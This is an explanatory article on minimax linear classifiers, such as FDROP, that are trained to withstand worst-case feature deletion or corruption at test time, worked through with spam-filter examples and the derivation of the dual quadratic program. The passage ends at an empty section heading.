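# Minimax classifiers robust to feature deletion and corruption at test time

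## Background: linear classifiers and features that fail after training

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, and supervised learning builds the rule from examples with known labels. Learning methods usually assume that later inputs will resemble the training examples. Minimax classifiers robust to feature deletion relax this assumption by allowing that some measurements available in training may be missing or wrong in use. They are trained to minimise the loss under the worst such damage, up to a fixed limit, rather than the loss on intact examples. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained a support vector machine this way. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, added two algorithms and proved bounds on the error of the resulting classifiers.

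### A spam filter with three features

A feature is one number that describes an input. Suppose a spam filter has three features, one for each of the words "hurricane", "donate" and "meeting". Each feature is 1 if the email contains its word and 0 if it does not. The label y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail.

A linear classifier has one weight w_j for each feature and a bias b. Its score for an input x is the weighted sum w·x + b. The sign of the score gives the prediction, and its size indicates the confidence. Suppose classifier A is a spam filter with weights 2.5, 0.5 and −1.5 and a bias of −1. A spam email with the words "hurricane" and "donate" gets the score 2.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 2, which is positive, so the filter correctly marks it as spam.

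The margin is the label times the score. It is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the confidence of that prediction. The spam email has a margin of 2. A legitimate email containing only the word "meeting" has a score of −2.5 and a margin of 2.5. Feature j adds y·w_j·x_j to the margin, and this amount is its margin contribution. In the spam email, "hurricane" contributes 2.5, "donate" contributes 0.5, and "meeting" contributes 0 because it does not occur.

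Training needs a measure of how badly a classifier does on an example. Counting mistakes is the obvious one, but the count is hard to minimise directly. The hinge loss is a substitute: the larger of zero and one minus the margin. It is zero for any margin of at least 1 and rises steadily below that. Since it is at least 1 on every misclassified example, the total hinge loss can never be smaller than the number of mistakes. A support vector machine (SVM) is the linear classifier that minimises

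½‖w‖² + C · Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b)),

where the sum runs over the m training examples, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and the constant C sets how much the losses count against the size of the weights.

Without the word "hurricane", the spam email's score under classifier A drops to 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the email passes as legitimate and the hinge loss rises from 0 to 1.5. The classifier fails because it put most of its weight on a word that later disappeared, even though nothing was wrong with the training.

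### How features fail

The "hurricane" example comes from Globerson and Roweis, who point out that the vocabulary of spam changes quickly, so a word that is highly predictive in the training set may not occur in later mail. They also describe a face recognition system that takes its images from a digital camera. Over time a few of the camera's pixels die, and a classifier that depends heavily on any one of them performs worse. Their other examples are networks of unreliable sensors and the cortex, which keeps working although thousands of neurons die each day.

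Dekel and colleagues describe a system for medical diagnosis in which each feature is the result of a test. The people who build the training set perform every test on every patient, but in practice some tests will be missing because of technical difficulties or because different insurance policies cover different tests. A contaminated blood sample instead replaces a group of results with noise and leaves the others intact.

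*FeatureBoost* (O'Sullivan, Langford and colleagues, 2000) gives two examples. Neural networks trained to steer a car typically came to rely on the edges of the road, which disappear in tunnels and behind passing trucks, although the painted centre line would often have worked as well. The second example is a model that predicts the risk of death from pneumonia, with 30 features available before admission to hospital and 35 only afterwards. A model trained on all 65 predicts poorly for patients who are not yet in hospital, and does worse than a model trained without the hospital measurements.

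A feature can fail in several ways. Its value may be random, stuck at a constant, or known to be missing. Globerson and Roweis work with *deletion*, which sets the feature to zero. This suits dead pixels and word counts, where zero means that the word is absent. *Corruption* replaces the value with noise or some other value, as in the contaminated blood sample. In both cases the training data are complete and correct. Most earlier work on noise dealt with learning from a noisy training set, which Dekel and colleagues call "entirely orthogonal" to their problem.

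All of these cases also require the surviving features to still carry information about the label. Dekel and colleagues say their method depends on this redundancy. If only one feature is informative about the label, no training method will help once that feature is gone.

### Adversaries and accidents

Features can fail by accident, as when a pixel dies, or be changed deliberately, as when a spammer rewrites an email to get it through a filter. In this literature, an adversary is an opponent who chooses the damage based on the classifier, possibly with full knowledge of its weights. Missing medical tests fall somewhere between accident and attack, because nobody withholds a test to mislead the system, but insurance policies do not remove tests at random either.

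*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) measured how much a deliberate opponent can weaken a spam filter. The filter used naive Bayes, which combines a separate probability for each word, and was tested on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. It missed 94 spam messages before any attack, and all 481 after a simulated spammer added up to 20 well-chosen innocent words to each. A second filter, designed to expect exactly this attack, missed 93. The result depends on generous assumptions, since each side knew the other's costs and the second filter faced the strategy it expected. Even so, the first filter's failure shows that an average error rate is a poor guide to how a filter will perform against an opponent who chooses his changes.

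A classifier that tolerates only deletions has no guarantee against a spammer who adds innocent words. Dalvi's spammer alters only spam and incurs a penalty for each change, whereas the adversary in the deletion model may remove features from examples of either class, up to a limit. Some limit is necessary because an adversary who could delete everything would leave nothing to classify.

A guarantee against an adversary also covers accidental failures within the same limit on deletions. The worst-case hinge loss of an example is the largest loss that any permitted deletion can cause, so it bounds the loss from any permitted set of failures, whatever the cause, and the average loss when such sets fail at random. Dekel and colleagues write that a classifier trained to tolerate adversarial noise "will certainly" cope with less deliberate noise, which is correct as a statement about this upper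 bound, within the limit. However, worst-case training does not necessarily give the lowest *average* loss when failures are random, since random failures seldom hit the most harmful set. Globerson and Roweis considered training for random deletion but decided against it because the assumed statistics of deletion might be wrong, whereas worst-case training requires only the limit.

### Minimax

A minimax choice is the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Globerson and Roweis describe the problem as a game between two players. The first chooses the classifier's weights, and the second sees them and then deletes the features whose removal harms the classifier most.

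Classifier B has the same bias as classifier A, −1, but its weights are 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5. Both give the intact spam email a score of 2. Their hinge losses on it are as follows.

| | Nothing deleted | "hurricane" deleted | "donate" deleted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Classifier B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On this email minimax picks B, which still classifies it as spam after either word is removed. But B misclassifies a charity's legitimate newsletter with only the word "donate", giving it a score of +0.5, while A correctly gives it −0.5. The worst-case losses on the newsletter are 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B. If the training set consists of such newsletters and such spam emails, B has the lower total only when the spam emails outnumber the newsletters. Worst-case training therefore spreads weight across features only when, over the training set,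 this reduces the loss from missing features by more than it increases the loss from relying on weaker ones.

### Why ordinary regularisation is not enough

Regularisation adds a penalty on the weights to the training loss, to keep the classifier from fitting chance patterns in a small sample. The SVM uses the penalty ½‖w‖², known as L2 regularisation. Because the weights are squared, one large weight adds more to the penalty than several small ones with the same sum. For example, if three features all equal the label, a single weight of 1 gives a margin of 1 with a penalty of ½, while three weights of 1/3 give the same margin with a penalty of 1/6.

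Globerson and Roweis acknowledge that penalizing the weights already gives some protection against the loss of a feature, but they object that this strategy is "very generic". The penalty depends only on the weights, whereas deleting feature j from an example reduces the margin by y·w_j·x_j, which also depends on the data.

A linear classifier trained with an L2 penalty can lose almost all of its margin when one feature is deleted. Suppose feature 1 equals the label, feature 2 equals one tenth of the label, and there is no bias. The smallest weights that reach a margin of 1 are about 0.99 and 0.099. Feature 1 then supplies 99% of the margin, and deleting it leaves a margin of about 0.01. To keep a margin of 1 without feature 1, the second weight would have to be 10, about a hundred times larger. The L2 penalty does not push the second weight up, but worst-case training does, because it also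 minimises the loss after deletion. The constant C determines how far the weight rises.

Dekel and colleagues similarly point out that if a feature happens to equal the correct label, an L2-regularised method is likely to put most of its weight on that feature. L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, is worse at spreading weight across features because it favours classifiers with few non-zero weights. In the calculation above, it would give feature 2 no weight. Dekel and colleagues instead limit the largest single weight (L∞ regularisation), which favours classifiers that use many features.

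### Earlier work

The idea of preparing for lost features is older than the minimax treatment. In 2000 O'Sullivan and colleagues trained a series of models, each time removing features that the previous model had relied on, and combined their predictions by vote. This made predictions more robust to random corruption of the test data, but the method had no strong theoretical guarantee. Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002), in *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, minimised the worst-case probability of error when only the mean and covariance of each class are known. In 2003 El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis published a report on robust classification with interval data. By Globerson and Roweis's account, it assumes each data point lies somewhere in an ellipsoidal region and seeks the classifier that is best in the worst case. Dalvi and colleagues published their spam game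 in 2004. In 2006 Globerson and Roweis also considered the worst case, but with uncertainty about whether a feature is present rather than where a point lies. Dekel and Shamir presented a linear-programming method with risk bounds at a conference in 2008, in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*. The longer journal version with Xiao, which appeared online in 2009 and in print in 2010, has complete proofs, a faster solver and larger experiments.

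### Convex problems, linear programs and duality

Solving an optimisation problem means finding the values of some variables that make an objective as small as possible while satisfying given constraints. Most such problems are hard to solve, and convex problems are the main exception. A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, so a point that is lowest among its neighbours is lowest overall. In a convex problem, the objective is convex and the points that satisfy the constraints form a convex region, which contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

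The hinge loss is convex in the weights, and the maximum of several convex functions is also convex. The worst-case hinge loss is therefore convex, because it is the maximum of the hinge losses for all permitted deletions. The remaining difficulty is the number of possible deletions, which is about 17 trillion for each example when any 10 of 100 features may fail.

An optimization problem can be easy to solve even with this many constraints. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, give the example of choosing the powers of a set of lamps to light a surface evenly. The problem stays easy if no 10 lamps together may use more than half of the total power. This rule covers every possible group of 10, but it only limits the sum of the ten largest powers, which is a convex function. Requiring instead that at most half of the lamps be on makes the problem extremely difficult.

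In a linear program, the objective and all constraints are linear. No formula gives the solution, but reliable algorithms find it in time roughly proportional to the number of constraints times the square of the number of variables, when there are at least as many constraints as variables. A quadratic program also has linear constraints, but its objective may contain squares. The quadratic programs that matter here are all convex, including the SVM. The SVM's quadratic program replaces each example's hinge loss with a new variable ξ_i, requires ξ_i ≥ 0 and ξ_i ≥ 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b), and minimises ½‖w‖² + C·Σ_i ξ_i. At the minimum, each ξ_i is as small as its constraints allow, so it equals the hinge loss.

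The dual of a minimisation problem is the problem of finding the best lower bound on its optimum. Tibshirani (2019), in *Convex Optimization for Statistics and Machine Learning*, introduces the idea with a small linear program: minimise x + y subject to x + y ≥ 2 and x, y ≥ 0. The first constraint gives the bound 2. If the objective is instead x + 3y, it equals (x + y) + 2y, where the first part is at least 2 and the second at least 0, so the bound is again 2. The point x = 2, y = 0 attains it. In general, one multiplies the constraints by non-negative numbers and adds them so that the sum never exceeds the objective. The dual problem is to choose the multipliers that give the highest bound.

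If a linear program has a finite optimum, the best bound from its dual equals that optimum. This property, called strong duality, allows a maximisation to be replaced by a minimisation with the same value, and vice versa. In minimax training, the adversary's choice of features is a maximisation inside a minimisation over the weights. If that maximisation can be written as a linear program, replacing it with its dual gives a single minimisation over the weights and the multipliers together.

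## What the adversary may delete, and the loss it can cause

In the model of Globerson and Roweis, the adversary knows the weights and the true label. For each example, it chooses K of the d features and sets them to zero. The deletion budget K is a whole number and is the same for every example. Globerson and Roweis treat the bias as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1. The adversary cannot delete this feature, and the penalty on the weights does not apply to it.

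Let α_ij be 1 if the adversary deletes feature j from example i, and 0 if it does not. The worst-case hinge loss of example i is

h_i(w, b) = max over α_i of max(0, 1 − y_i(Σ_j (1 − α_ij)·w_j·x_ij + b)), where Σ_j α_ij = K.

Training minimises ½‖w‖² + C·Σ_i h_i(w, b), the SVM objective with h_i in place of the ordinary hinge loss. Globerson and Roweis call this method FDROP.

This adversary is stronger than most real opponents. A spammer, for example, knows that his email is spam but may know little about the filter. Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis acknowledge this in a later chapter on the method in *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008). They also restate the definition by treating each training example as a set of damaged copies, one for each possible deletion, and counting the classifier's largest loss on any copy.

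### Sorting instead of searching

For a linear classifier, nobody has to generate the cloud. Deleting a set of features lowers the margin by exactly the sum of their margin contributions, y_i·w_j·x_ij, and the hinge loss never falls when the margin does. The worst set therefore consists of the K features with the largest contributions. If a set left out one of these in favour of a feature with a smaller contribution, swapping the two would lower the margin further. With s_i as the sum of the K largest contributions,

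h_i(w, b) = max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b) + s_i).

(The 2006 paper has "minimized" at this step, but the correct word is "maximised".) Sorting the contributions takes time proportional to d log d, whereas the number of sets grows rapidly with K.

Suppose an example has five features with contributions 1.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2, and the bias is zero. The intact margin is 2.5 and the hinge loss is 0. With K = 2, the adversary has ten pairs to choose from, but it can find the most damaging pair by sorting the contributions and deleting the two largest, 1.2 and 0.9. The margin then falls to 0.4, so the prediction is still correct, but the hinge loss rises to 0.6.

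| K | Contributions deleted | Margin left | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2, 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.2, 0.9, 0.5 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | all five | 0 | 1 |

One deletion causes no loss here because the margin stays above 1. Three deletions are enough to cause a mistake. The loss drops at K = 5 because of a peculiarity of the definition, discussed below.

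Sorting also works for some kinds of corruption other than deletion, as long as the harms done through each feature add together. In *Convex Learning with Invariances*, Teo, Globerson and colleagues (2007) let the adversary multiply up to K word counts by any factor between l and u. Deletion is the case l = 0 and u = 1. Their algorithm sorts the contributions and works inwards from both ends of the list. At each step, it compares the harm from shrinking the largest remaining contribution with the harm from inflating the most negative one.

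For one spam data set they settled on limits of 0.5 and 8. With those limits and K = 2, the adversary in the five-feature example would start with the feature that contributes −0.2, which a deleting adversary leaves until last. Multiplying it by 8 lowers the margin by 1.4. Halving the feature that contributes 1.2 lowers it by another 0.6, which leaves 0.5. In an email, this corresponds to repeating innocent words and using a suspicious one less often. Scaling still does not cover the spammer of Dalvi and colleagues, who adds innocent words that were not there before, because a feature with value zero stays at zero when multiplied.

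### Resting on one feature or on many

The margin before deletion is a poor predictor of the margin after it. Suppose one classifier gets its whole margin of 2.5 from a single feature, while another gets 0.5 from each of five. Deleting that single feature reduces the first classifier's margin to 0 and raises its loss to 1. The second classifier still has a margin of 2 after one deletion and 1 after three, so its loss stays at 0 until the fourth deletion raises it to 0.5.

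For a given intact margin, equal contributions from all features are the best possible defence against deletion. The K largest of d numbers have an average at least as high as the average of all d. If the classifier has no bias term, the worst K deletions therefore reduce an intact margin M to at most M(1 − K/d), and equal contributions reach this limit. To have zero loss after the deletions, a classifier needs an intact margin of at least d/(d − K). That is 1.67 for five features and K = 2, but only 1.07 for 784 features and K = 50. Robustness would thus require only a slightly larger margin if the evidence were spread evenly over hundreds of features. But evidence is rarely spread so evenly, and a classifier that gives weak features as much influence as strong ones may make more mistakes on intact data.

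Dekel and colleagues limit the largest single weight for this reason. However, the adversary ranks features by their contributions, which depend on the features' values as well as their weights. A feature whose value is zero contributes nothing. If an email contains only three words that the filter knows, an adversary with a budget of K = 3 can remove all the evidence for the correct label, however evenly the filter spreads its weights.

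With a fixed budget, the adversary can therefore do much more damage to short emails than to long ones. Once it has removed all the favourable evidence, the loss is at least 1 − b for a spam email and at least 1 + b for a legitimate one. Together, one short email of each kind adds at least 2 to the total training loss, whatever the weights and bias. If K is large enough to remove all the favourable evidence from many of the training examples, those examples can hardly guide training.

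### Exactly K deletions, or up to K

Globerson and Roweis write that the adversary may delete "up to K features", but their formula requires the α_ij to sum to exactly K. The chapter in *Dataset Shift* omits "up to" and keeps the equation. Other work sets an upper limit. Teo and colleagues allow changes to at most K features, and Dekel and colleagues, who give each feature its own value, limit the total value of the deleted features. *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022), from the later literature on attacks that change a few inputs, lets the adversary alter at most k coordinates.

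An exact budget can force the adversary to help the classifier. In the table above, an adversary with K = 5 has to delete the feature that contributes −0.2, which was pushing the score towards the wrong answer. The loss falls from 1.2 to 1. An adversary allowed to delete up to five features would stop after four.

The effect can be worse on an example that the classifier already gets wrong. Suppose the contributions are 0.3, −0.4 and −0.5, so the intact margin is −0.6 and the intact loss is 1.6. An adversary who must delete exactly two features does the most damage by removing 0.3 and −0.4, which leaves a margin of −0.5 and a loss of 1.5, lower than the intact loss. An adversary who may delete up to two would remove only 0.3, for a loss of 1.9. The exact version therefore does not always bound the loss from fewer than K failures, and the guarantee for accidental failures holds in general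 only for the at-most version.

The two versions differ only if fewer than K features have a contribution of zero or more. Otherwise the adversary can make all K deletions without removing a feature that helps it. It can usually use its spare deletions on zero entries, which changes nothing. For example, suppose the three-word spam filter from the previous section receives a legitimate email that contains only "meeting". An adversary forced to delete two features deletes "meeting" and one of the absent words, which has the same effect as deleting "meeting" alone.

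Text data nearly always has enough zeros. The largest spam experiment in Quiñonero Candela and colleagues has 206,908 features and K = 14. The exact budget would make a difference there only if at least 206,895 words occurred in one email and counted against its true label. Images of handwritten digits also contain many zeros because they are mostly empty background. The distinction is more likely to matter with a small panel of medical tests, where every feature has a non-zero value and K may be a large share of d.

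An exact deletion budget is easy to turn into an upper limit by adding K dummy features that are always zero, which the adversary can delete instead of real ones. The algorithm of Teo and colleagues achieves the same result without dummies. When the largest remaining contribution is negative, it multiplies a feature by u = 1, which leaves the feature unchanged.

### One set for all examples

A camera with dead pixels loses the same pixels in every picture. Per-example deletion is too pessimistic for this camera, because it lets the adversary pick new pixels each time. Globerson and Roweis therefore also consider uniform deletion, where the adversary chooses one set of K features and removes it from all m examples. It looks for the set that causes the largest total loss,

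max over α of Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i(Σ_j (1 − α_j)·w_j·x_ij + b)), where Σ_j α_j = K.

This total can never exceed the per-example total, since an adversary who chooses separately for each example could choose the same set every time. It can be far smaller. Suppose there is no bias and each of 100 examples gets a margin of 1 from a feature that no other example has. With K = 1, per-example deletion causes a total loss of 100 and uniform deletion a loss of 1. Training against per-example deletion protects against dead pixels, but it may sacrifice accuracy to guard against damage that no camera would suffer.

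The uniform problem is still convex in the weights, because its worst case is again a maximum of convex functions. Teo and colleagues prove this more generally, for any collection of transformations the adversary may apply. But convexity in the weights does not give a quick way to find the worst set, and sorting no longer works.

The adversary's best single deletion may not be part of its best pair. In a set of three emails, for example, two each get a margin contribution of 1 from feature A and 1 from feature B, and the third gets its whole margin of 1 from feature C. All three have zero loss when intact. If the adversary may delete one feature, it should delete C, for a loss of 1, because deleting A or B leaves the first two emails with a margin of 1 and no loss. Ranking the features by total contribution would have put C last. If the adversary may delete two features, it should delete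 A and B, for a total loss of 2.

The adversary is now maximising a convex function of α. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that maximising a *concave* function is tractable because it is the same as minimising a convex one. A convex function can have many local maxima, and finding one does not guarantee that it is the highest. Per-example deletion avoids this difficulty because each choice affects only one hinge loss, so the adversary can make that example's margin as low as possible. With a shared set, a deletion that increases the loss on one example may not increase it on another.

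Globerson and Roweis say that this maximisation "does not seem to be efficiently solvable". It is in fact NP-hard, because it includes the densest-k-subgraph problem as a special case. In that case, each feature represents a person and each example represents a pair of friends. The two friends' features each contribute 1 to the example's margin, and all other features contribute 0. Deleting one of the two leaves a margin of 1 and no loss, while deleting both causes a loss of 1. The total loss is therefore the number of friendships within the deleted set, so the adversary has to find the K people with the most friendships among themselves. Because the problem is NP-hard, no algorithm solves every case efficiently unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

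The remaining option is to try every set. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784, so there are 784 sets when K = 1 and 306,936 when K = 2, which a computer can check. For K = 10 there are about 2×10²². At a billion sets per second, checking them all would take about 700,000 years for a single choice of weights. Globerson and Roweis often needed a K of around ten in their experiments, so they regard the uniform method as often inapplicable. For the dead camera pixels, this means training against a more pessimistic problem because a computer can solve it.

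### The opposite of feature selection

Feature selection means finding a small set of features that is enough to predict the label. The adversary seems to do something similar, since it also seeks out the features that matter most. Globerson and Roweis illustrate this with handwritten digits, using classifiers trained on 50 images of each digit and an adversary that deletes 50 pixels. The adversary removes the pixels that distinguish one digit from another, so a five looks much like a three, an eight like a five, and a nine like a seven.

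The features whose loss does the most damage are not necessarily the best ones to keep. If two features are identical and each predicts the label perfectly, either would be an excellent choice for a classifier limited to one feature, but losing one may do no harm because the other is still there.

The two problems also differ mathematically. Suppose a selector may keep the best K features of each example, again found by sorting. The margin is then s_i plus the bias term, and the loss is

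max(0, 1 − y_i·b − s_i).

The term s_i is convex in the weights because it is the largest of the sums over all sets of K features. The lecture slides *Convex functions* give this proof for the sum of the r largest components of a vector. The deletion loss adds s_i and so remains convex, while the selection loss subtracts it, which generally destroys convexity.

An example with two features shows the difference between selection and deletion. Suppose both features equal the label, K = 1, and there is no bias. With weights (1, 0) or (0, 1), the selector keeps the feature with weight 1 and has zero loss. Halfway between them, at (½, ½), it can keep only a margin of ½, so its loss is ½. The selector's loss is therefore not convex, because a convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. Its loss is lowest when all the weight is on one feature, and the training algorithm has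 to guess which. The adversary causes a loss of 1 at either end and ½ at the midpoint, so under deletion it is better to split the weight between the features.

The usual form of feature selection, which uses one set of features for all examples, is even harder. The problem is no longer convex in the weights, and when there are many features, Globerson and Roweis see no way to find the best set except by enumerating the possible sets. Of the four problems, only per-example deletion is both convex in the weights and easy to evaluate for given weights.

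Globerson and Roweis suggest using this to select features, by training FDROP and keeping the features that its adversary deletes most often. They report that initial evaluations gave results similar to InfoGain, a standard method that ranks features by how much each reduces uncertainty about the label. They give no figures, and the 2008 chapter repeats the suggestion without the comparison, so the idea has little published evidence behind it.

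## Turning the worst case into one quadratic program

Sorting the margin contributions gives the worst-case loss for fixed weights, but the ranking of the features changes as training searches over the weights. Globerson and Roweis handle this by writing the adversary's choice as a linear program and replacing that program with its dual. This gives a single quadratic program that standard software can solve.

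Most of the derivation concerns one example at a time. For that example, let c_j stand for y·w_j·x_j, the margin contribution of feature j.

### From whole deletions to fractions

The adversary's gain s is the amount by which its deletions lower the margin:

s = max over α of Σ_j α_j·c_j, where every α_j is 0 or 1 and Σ_j α_j = K.

A linear program cannot require its variables to be whole numbers. Globerson and Roweis therefore let each α_j take any value from 0 to 1, as if the adversary could delete 60% of one feature and 40% of another. This change, known as a relaxation, gives the adversary more options, so its gain could in principle go up.

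Allowing partial deletions does not raise the adversary's maximum gain, because splitting a deletion between two features never gains more than deleting the one with the larger contribution. In the five-feature example from the previous section, the contributions are 1.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2, and K = 2. Suppose the adversary deletes all of feature 1, 60% of feature 2 and 40% of feature 3. Its gain is 1.2 + 0.54 + 0.2 = 1.94. Moving the 40% from feature 3 to feature 2 deletes feature 2 entirely and raises the gain to 2.1.

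The same move works for any contributions. The α_j add up to a whole number, so if one is fractional, at least one other must be too. The adversary can then lower the α_j of the feature with the smaller contribution and raise the other by the same amount, until one of them reaches 0 or 1. Each such shift never lowers the gain and removes at least one fraction, so none are left after at most d shifts.

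Globerson and Roweis make the argument geometrically. The constraints enclose a region with flat sides, a linear function over such a region reaches its maximum at a corner, and at every corner of this one all the α_j are 0 or 1. Either way, K has to be a whole number. With K = 1.5, the best choice in the example would be to delete feature 1 and half of feature 2. If deleting some features uses up more of the budget than deleting others, the best choice can also include deleting a fraction of a feature, and Dekel and colleagues have to deal with that case in their version.

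The relaxation is also harmless for uniform deletion, but it does not help, because a sum of hinge losses is not linear in α.

### Why the maximum cannot go straight into the training problem

Training minimises over the weights, while the adversary maximises over α. Adding the α_j to the minimisation variables would give the wrong answer, because the solver would pick the deletions that minimise the loss. In the five-feature example, it would delete the contributions 0.1 and −0.2, which raises the margin from 2.5 to 2.6.

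Another difficulty is that the gain contains the products α_j·w_j. A product of two variables is not convex, since it is 0 at the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) but ¼ at their midpoint (½, ½). Globerson and Roweis give this as their reason for using the dual. The later chapter in Quiñonero Candela and colleagues adds that the dual replaces the maximisation with a minimisation.

Writing one constraint for every set of K features would avoid α and still give a quadratic program, since each constraint is linear in the weights. But there are too many sets for this to be practical unless K is very small.

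### The dual of the adversary's problem

The dual of a maximisation is the search for the lowest upper bound on its value. Here the bound uses a number z, which may be positive or negative, and a number v_j ≥ 0 for each feature. They must satisfy z + v_j ≥ c_j for every j. Then, for any deletions that the adversary may choose,

Σ_j α_j·c_j ≤ Σ_j α_j·(z + v_j) = K·z + Σ_j α_j·v_j ≤ K·z + Σ_j v_j.

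The first inequality holds because no α_j is negative, the equality because the α_j add up to K, and the last inequality because no α_j is greater than 1. Every permitted choice of z and v therefore gives an upper bound on the adversary's gain. The dual problem is to find the lowest one:

minimise K·z + Σ_j v_j, subject to z + v_j ≥ c_j and v_j ≥ 0 for every j.

One can think of z as a fixed amount counted once for each deletion, and of v_j as the amount by which feature j's contribution exceeds z. For a given z, the smallest permitted v_j is c_j − z if that is positive and 0 otherwise. In the five-feature example with K = 2, different values of z give the following bounds.

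| z | v | K·z + Σv_j |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.1 |
| 1.2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.4 |

The lowest bound is 2.1, which equals the sum of the two largest contributions. Any z from 0.5 to 0.9 attains it. Below 0.5, more than two contributions exceed z, so raising z by a small amount adds 2 times that amount to K·z but reduces the sum of the v_j by at least 3 times that amount. Above 0.9, at most one contribution exceeds z, so raising z adds more to K·z than it takes off the sum of the v_j.

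Strong duality for linear programs guarantees that the lowest bound equals the adversary's gain, which is also easy to check directly. When z is the K-th largest contribution, the v_j add up to the sum of the K largest contributions minus K·z. Adding K·z back gives the sum of the K largest.

This is a textbook calculation. Vert (2006) set the sum of the largest elements of a vector as a homework exercise in *Nonlinear programming*, taking it from Boyd and Vandenberghe's book. CVXPY, a Python package for convex optimisation, has a built-in function for the sum of the k largest values, so its users can enter the worst-case loss without deriving the dual by hand.

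### Allowing fewer than K deletions

The derivation so far assumes that the adversary deletes exactly K features. If it may delete up to K, the α_j sum to at most K, and replacing Σ_j α_j·z with K·z is valid only when z is nonnegative. This version therefore needs only one more constraint per example, z ≥ 0.

Allowing negative z makes no difference in the five-feature example with K = 2, because the best z is already positive. With K = 5, an exact budget forces the adversary to delete all five features, for a gain of 2.5, and the dual reaches this value at z = −0.2 with v = (1.4, 1.1, 0.7, 0.3, 0). If z must be non-negative, the best choice is z = 0, and the bound rises to 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 2.7, which is the gain of an adversary who stops after four deletions. Dekel and colleagues start from an upper limit on the damage, so the corresponding variable in their program is non-negative.

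### The complete program

The training problem is now a minimisation over the weights that contains a smaller minimisation for each example. Because the hinge loss never falls when the adversary's gain rises, a solver can carry out all of them together. Restoring the index i for the examples and writing ξ_i for the worst-case hinge loss, FDROP becomes

minimise ½‖w‖² + C·Σ_i ξ_i

over w, b, ξ, z and v, subject to these constraints for every example i and feature j:

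- ξ_i ≥ 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b) + K·z_i + Σ_j v_ij
- ξ_i ≥ 0
- z_i + v_ij ≥ y_i·w_j·x_ij
- v_ij ≥ 0

All the constraints are linear because the y_i and x_ij are fixed training data, and only the penalty on the weights contains squares. Globerson and Roweis use one more variable per example, t_i, as an upper bound on the adversary's gain. Substituting K·z_i + Σ_j v_ij for t_i gives the slightly shorter program above.

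In the five-feature example with K = 2, setting z = 0.5 and v = (0.7, 0.4, 0, 0, 0) turns the first constraint into ξ ≥ 1 − 2.5 + 2.1 = 0.6, the same loss that sorting gave. The constraints also permit worse choices, such as z = 0, which would require ξ ≥ 1.2. But overestimating the adversary's gain can only raise the objective, so at the minimum each ξ_i equals the true worst-case loss.

This works only because the gain has a plus sign in front of it. In feature selection the sign is a minus, so the minimisation would make z_i and v_ij as large as possible, and the loss would drop to zero regardless of the weights.

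Globerson and Roweis mention in a footnote that other losses, such as the log loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), would be interesting. The derivation still works because this loss also increases as the margin falls. The combined problem is still convex, but it is no longer a quadratic program.

### What the weights are made of

The complete program has a dual of its own, which shows how the training examples determine the weights. Deriving it takes the same kind of bound as before, this time from below. Multiply the first constraint for example i by a number β_i ≥ 0 and the constraint on z_i + v_ij by a number μ_ij ≥ 0. At any point that satisfies the constraints, the objective is then at least

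½‖w‖² + C·Σ_i ξ_i + Σ_i β_i·(1 − y_i(w·x_i + b) + K·z_i + Σ_j v_ij − ξ_i) + Σ_ij μ_ij·(y_i·w_j·x_ij − z_i − v_ij),

because both brackets are zero or negative there. To get a lower bound that holds everywhere, one minimises this expression over the original variables:

- The bias b and the prices z_i can take any value, so the expression has no minimum unless their coefficients are zero. This requires Σ_i β_i·y_i = 0 and Σ_j μ_ij = K·β_i.
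- The losses ξ_i and the amounts v_ij can grow without limit, so their coefficients must not be negative. This requires β_i ≤ C and μ_ij ≤ β_i.
- For the weights, setting the derivative to zero gives w_j = Σ_i y_i·(β_i − μ_ij)·x_ij.

This leaves the dual problem, which is to maximize Σ_i β_i − ½‖w‖² under the listed conditions, with w given by the last formula. It is a convex quadratic program with the same optimal value as the original problem. Under an at-most budget, the condition on the μ_ij becomes Σ_j μ_ij ≤ K·β_i.

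The result is easier to read after dividing μ_ij by β_i. Calling the ratio λ_ij, the weights are

w_j = Σ_i β_i·y_i·(1 − λ_ij)·x_ij, where 0 ≤ λ_ij ≤ 1 and Σ_j λ_ij = K.

An ordinary SVM has the same formula without the factor 1 − λ_ij, so its weight vector is a weighted sum of the training examples, with a minus sign for those labelled −1. FDROP's weight vector is a weighted sum of *partly deleted* examples, where λ_ij is the fraction of feature j deleted from example i. The fractions for each example add up to K.

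Each β_i sets how much example i influences the weights. In an SVM, an example with a margin above 1 gets β_i = 0 and has no influence. FDROP applies the same rule to the margin left after the worst K deletions. If the five-feature example had its listed contributions under the trained weights, an SVM would give it β_i = 0, because its intact margin is 2.5. FDROP with K = 2 would give it the maximum influence, β_i = C, because the deletions reduce its margin to 0.4.

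### Fractions as odds

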